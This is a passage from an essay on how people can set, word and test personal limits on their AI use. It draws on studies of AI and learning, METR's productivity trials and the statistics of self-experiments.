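Every device of this kind can be bypassed. A person who blocks ChatGPT on a laptop can still use it on a phone. But present bias is mostly a problem when the easy option is very easy, and having to find the phone and type out the question may be enough to make someone keep trying on their own for another five minutes.

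### Tutor modes and doing without

A tutor mode, which makes a chatbot guide the user instead of answering, saves the user from writing careful instructions each time. But Kapoor and colleagues' study suggests that people will easily leave it if the answer is one click away, and with a commercial chatbot they can just open an ordinary chat. A tutor mode is therefore more useful as a default setting than as a way to stop people from getting direct answers.

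The off switch needn't be a bad thing if the user decides in advance when to press it. A student could allow herself to see the full solution after 40 minutes without progress, or once her own program runs, so that she can compare the two. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest that the software could release a solution only to students who have been stuck for a long time.

Not using AI at all is the easiest limit to interpret, because any use breaks it. In the ICML survey, a smaller share of reviewers admitted breaking the full ban than the partial rule. The comparison is slightly unfair to the partial rule, because many of the reviewers under it had asked to use AI. Still, some reviewers thought any permitted use would gradually grow, much as Dynomight warned.

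Padiyath and colleagues also conclude that some students may be better off not using AI, and that teachers shouldn't treat this as a failure. But abstaining means giving up useful help too, such as the practice questions that seemed to help Gallegos's students. For most people it seems more sensible to give up AI for one kind of task, or for one term, than entirely. Someone who has twice tried and dropped a partial limit has good reason to try a complete one.

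### From a resolution to a rule

Suppose a policy analyst in a government department has decided to "do more of my own writing". She means it, but nothing at work will prompt her to start, and she can always put it off until tomorrow. The table restates her resolution as a rule with four parts.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | When I start a memo that recommends a decision, |
| Action | I'll write the recommendation and my reasons in a blank document before I open Claude. After that, I may ask it for objections but not for sentences. |
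| Exception | If my manager gives me less than two hours for the memo, Claude may draft it. I'll note the date under this rule. |
| Review date | On Friday 29 January, I'll decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule. |

The trigger is an event that she can't easily miss. It also leaves out most of her writing, including reminders and minutes, which she may gain nothing from writing herself. The action starts with something to do, and it draws the line between objections and sentences because she would notice herself crossing it. "Use Claude only for light help" would leave her to work out what "light" meant, just as the NeurIPS authors had to work out what copy-editing meant.

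The rule includes an exception because the students in Padiyath and colleagues' study dropped their rules when they faced deadlines. She will probably get urgent memos, and it's better to allow for them than to break the rule when the first one arrives. But she needs to word the exception carefully. "If I'm very busy" would apply almost every week, and "if I have less than two hours left" would reward her for starting late. A short deadline set by her manager is a safer condition because she can't create one by putting off the work.

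She should keep the rule at the top of her memo template, where she will see it when she starts a memo. She could also log out of Claude at the end of each day, so that opening it the next morning takes a deliberate step.

Her colleagues may be turning out memos faster with AI, and that pressure is harder to deal with alone. She could agree the rule with one or two of them, so that none looks slow beside the others. She could also tell her manager that her recommendations will take an hour longer and explain why. If the manager says no, she has learned that the memos are a result task for her employer, and she may need to practise on something else.

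She will probably break the rule. When she does, she can write down the date and what happened, and apply the rule again to the next memo. If she wants to loosen it before January, she can write down the new version and have it take effect the next day, after she has finished the memo that made her want the change.

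## Test whether the limit changes anything

By 29 January, the analyst will probably have an opinion on whether writing her own recommendations has helped her. She shouldn't trust that opinion much, because people often misjudge what AI does for them.

### Why impressions mislead

At the end of their experiment at Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much access to AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. Students without access guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Students with access guessed that it had raised theirs by 3.0 points.

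The second guess was accurate on average, but that may have been partly luck. The same students estimated the gain for other people at 11.2 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 8. Students with AI also didn't notice the benefit at the time. Right after studying, they rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, yet they did better on the first test.

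People also misjudge whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed 246 jobs on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, so the programmers worked both with and without it. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer with AI.

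People make the same kind of mistake with very small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks it slowed them down by 10 seconds, because typing a question takes longer than adding two numbers.

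Using AI made people's judgment of it worse in this study, whereas at Middlebury the students who'd had access to AI had the more realistic view. Participants who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for participants who started without it. They were also more likely to think it was faster. People may mistake ease for speed, since in the same team's *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI made tasks feel easier without making them quicker overall. The Middlebury students took a test without AI before they made their guesses, which may have shown them how little of the help had lasted.

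AI can also make people overrate their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

### What happened to the slowdown

METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025, though people still cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down. The estimate was uncertain even then, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% slower. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated that similar trials could produce anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase.

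METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Chance could explain either result, but METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing. Some programmers wouldn't join if it meant doing half their work without AI, although lower pay may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

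METR therefore had to look for other designs. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. But a programmer who still avoids AI because of the 2025 slowdown is relying on a result that METR itself considers out of date.

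### Measure what the limit is for

It's worth checking whether a limit has changed how much AI you use before asking whether it helps. The contract study relied on students' own reports, which may not be accurate enough for this. In the first of Yu and colleagues' experiments, one group expected to use AI for 33% of the tasks, while a similar group that did the tasks used it for 47%. A chat history gives a better count than self-reports.

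After that, the right measure depends on why you set the limit.

| Purpose | What to measure | A simple way to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Unaided performance | Do one typical task a month without AI and have someone else mark it |
| Accuracy | Errors found later | Keep a list of corrections, and note whether AI had helped with the work |
| Efficiency | Total time | Count prompting, checking and later repairs as well as the first draft |
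| Voice | Readers' responses | Show a reader two pieces without saying which one AI helped with |

Measuring the wrong thing can reverse the result. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes the finished trial, which followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. AI improved the junior lawyers' drafts more than the senior lawyers', so a firm that looked only at drafts would have concluded that juniors gained most. But mainly the senior lawyers did better on a later task without AI.

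Timing only the first draft is misleading. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but colleagues took longer to review the code and more of it needed revision. Someone who finishes a report an hour sooner but leaves a colleague two hours of corrections hasn't saved time overall.

AI can also speed up work more than it increases the value of what people produce. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason may be that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building a dashboard their project doesn't need. Both figures are respondents' impressions, so they may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates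 of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

A test of whether the limit changes a writer's voice needs readers who don't know which pieces were written under it, since a label alone can change people's opinion of a text. Contractor and Reyes had three or four people grade each essay without knowing who had been allowed to use AI. A blogger could ask two regular readers to judge a few unpublished paragraphs the same way.

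### A trial on yourself

One person can copy METR's first design with a coin. In 2025 the software developer Mike Judge estimated how long each job would take without AI, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI for it. Kling quotes his account in *AI and Software Productivity*. After six weeks the difference between the two kinds of job was small enough to be due to chance, and Judge calculated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI made him faster or slower. His median slowdown was 21%, according to jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025). That is very close to METR's figure, but his data couldn't rule out a speedup.

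Six weeks wasn't enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the analyst flips a coin before each memo to decide whether to follow her rule or use Claude as she likes, and continues until she has written ten memos each way. Some memos are harder than others, so her times vary whether or not she follows the rule. The standard error of the difference between the two average times is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. Measured in standard deviations of her times, it is √(1/10 + 1/10) = √(2/10), or about 0.45 SD.

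Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For the analyst, that is 2.8 × 0.45, or about 1.25 SD. The table shows how slowly this required effect shrinks with more memos, and its size in minutes if her times have an SD of 40 minutes.

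| Memos each way | Standard error | Smallest effect likely to show | In minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.45 SD | 1.25 SD | 50 |
| 20 | 0.32 SD | 0.89 SD | 35 |
| 50 | 0.20 SD | 0.56 SD | 22 |
| 100 | 0.14 SD | 0.40 SD | 16 |
| 250 | 0.09 SD | 0.25 SD | 10 |

At two memos a week, the last row would take her nearly five years, and Claude would change many times before she finished.

A small trial can also mislead her when its result is statistically significant. With ten memos each way, only a measured gap of about 35 minutes or more would count as significant. If the true difference is 10 minutes, any significant result must be at least three and a half times the true size or in the wrong direction.

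The analyst can improve the trial a little by forecasting how long each memo will take before she flips the coin. Becker and colleagues had programmers forecast their times before randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each job, then used the forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty. If the analyst's forecasts explain half the variance in her times, she needs half as many memos. She should also write down each task before she flips the coin, and finish it whichever way the coin lands. Otherwise she may hold back the memos she dreads writing without AI, as METR's programmers did with their jobs.

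The coin suspends her limit half the time, so someone who has just managed to stop pasting every question into a chatbot probably shouldn't start again for an experiment.

This comparison also doesn't work well for skill. The analyst still has what she learned from writing one memo herself when she writes the next with Claude, so she can't measure the effect of practice by comparing the two sets of memos. A student could avoid this problem by flipping a coin for each topic in a course to decide whether to attempt every problem before asking AI or to ask straight away. A few weeks later, she would test herself on all the topics without AI. With 20 topics, though, she could detect only a very large effect.

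### What one person can and can't find out

The effect sizes in published trials can't go straight into this calculation. Those trials usually compare people, so their SD measures how much people differ, whereas a self-trial's SD measures how much one person's results vary from task to task. Suppose a limit raises test scores by 2.5 points and students' scores have an SD of 10, an effect of 0.25 SD. If one student's scores vary from test to test with an SD of 5, the same 2.5 points is 0.5 SD for her, and about 63 tests with the limit and 63 without would be enough. If her SD is 20, she would need about 1,000 of each.

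Either could happen. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites research by Fisher and colleagues in which the variance was up to four times as large within individuals as in groups. A fourfold difference in variance doubles the SD, as in the student's worse case. But Fisher's data were about things like fear and avoidance, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone's memos vary.

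Group studies have a different weakness, because an average may not fit a particular person. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of mood disorders, which are associated on average with higher levels of the hormone cortisol. When researchers followed 30 people over time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly between them. Similarly, a rule that helps most students may not help others.

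So neither the analyst's own trial nor anyone else's can establish a small effect on her. It makes sense for her to start from what group studies found and change her mind only if her own records show a large change. She can find out alone whether she kept the rule, whether memos now take her twice as long, and whether she can still write a recommendation when Claude is down.

Evidence about slow changes and rare events has to come from larger studies. If the memos she writes without AI get worse over a year, her AI use may be the cause, but so may a heavier workload or boredom with the job, and she can't know how her writing would have changed if she hadn't used AI. If she checks 20 of Claude's answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, the rate in the study of voting questions.

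### When to revise the limit

A limit can also stop making sense when the software changes. The programmer Evan Moses writes all the text on his blog himself. In *My Policy on AI*, Moses (2026) says he does this because he enjoys writing and because language models "as of now" write badly. The second reason will no longer apply if models learn to write well, and he seems to know this, since he also says that what AI is good for in programming is "changing weekly".

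That may be only a slight exaggeration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. AI's prose may improve more slowly, but any limit based on what AI does badly needs a review every few months.

The review can be short. Moses could keep two or three outlines that AI once turned into bad posts, give them to a current model and ask a reader to compare the results with his own versions. If the reader liked the AI's versions as much as his, he would have to drop that reason for the limit.

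If you set a limit to practise a skill, that reason still applies when models improve, because a better model doesn't give you the practice you skipped. It may make the skill less worth having, but whether you still want the skill is a separate decision. If you set a limit for the sake of sincerity, the reason gets stronger, because as chatbots get better at writing moving apologies, a moving apology becomes weaker evidence that the sender means it.

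These limits still apply when a new model is released, but they can end for other reasons. A student may pass the exam and never need statistics again, or a friend may say she'd rather have a clear message written with AI than a muddled one without it.

People often have several reasons for the same limit and mention the one that sounds most objective. They can find out which reasons matter by imagining a model that does the task perfectly. Moses could no longer complain about clichés, but he would presumably keep writing his own posts because he'd still enjoy it.
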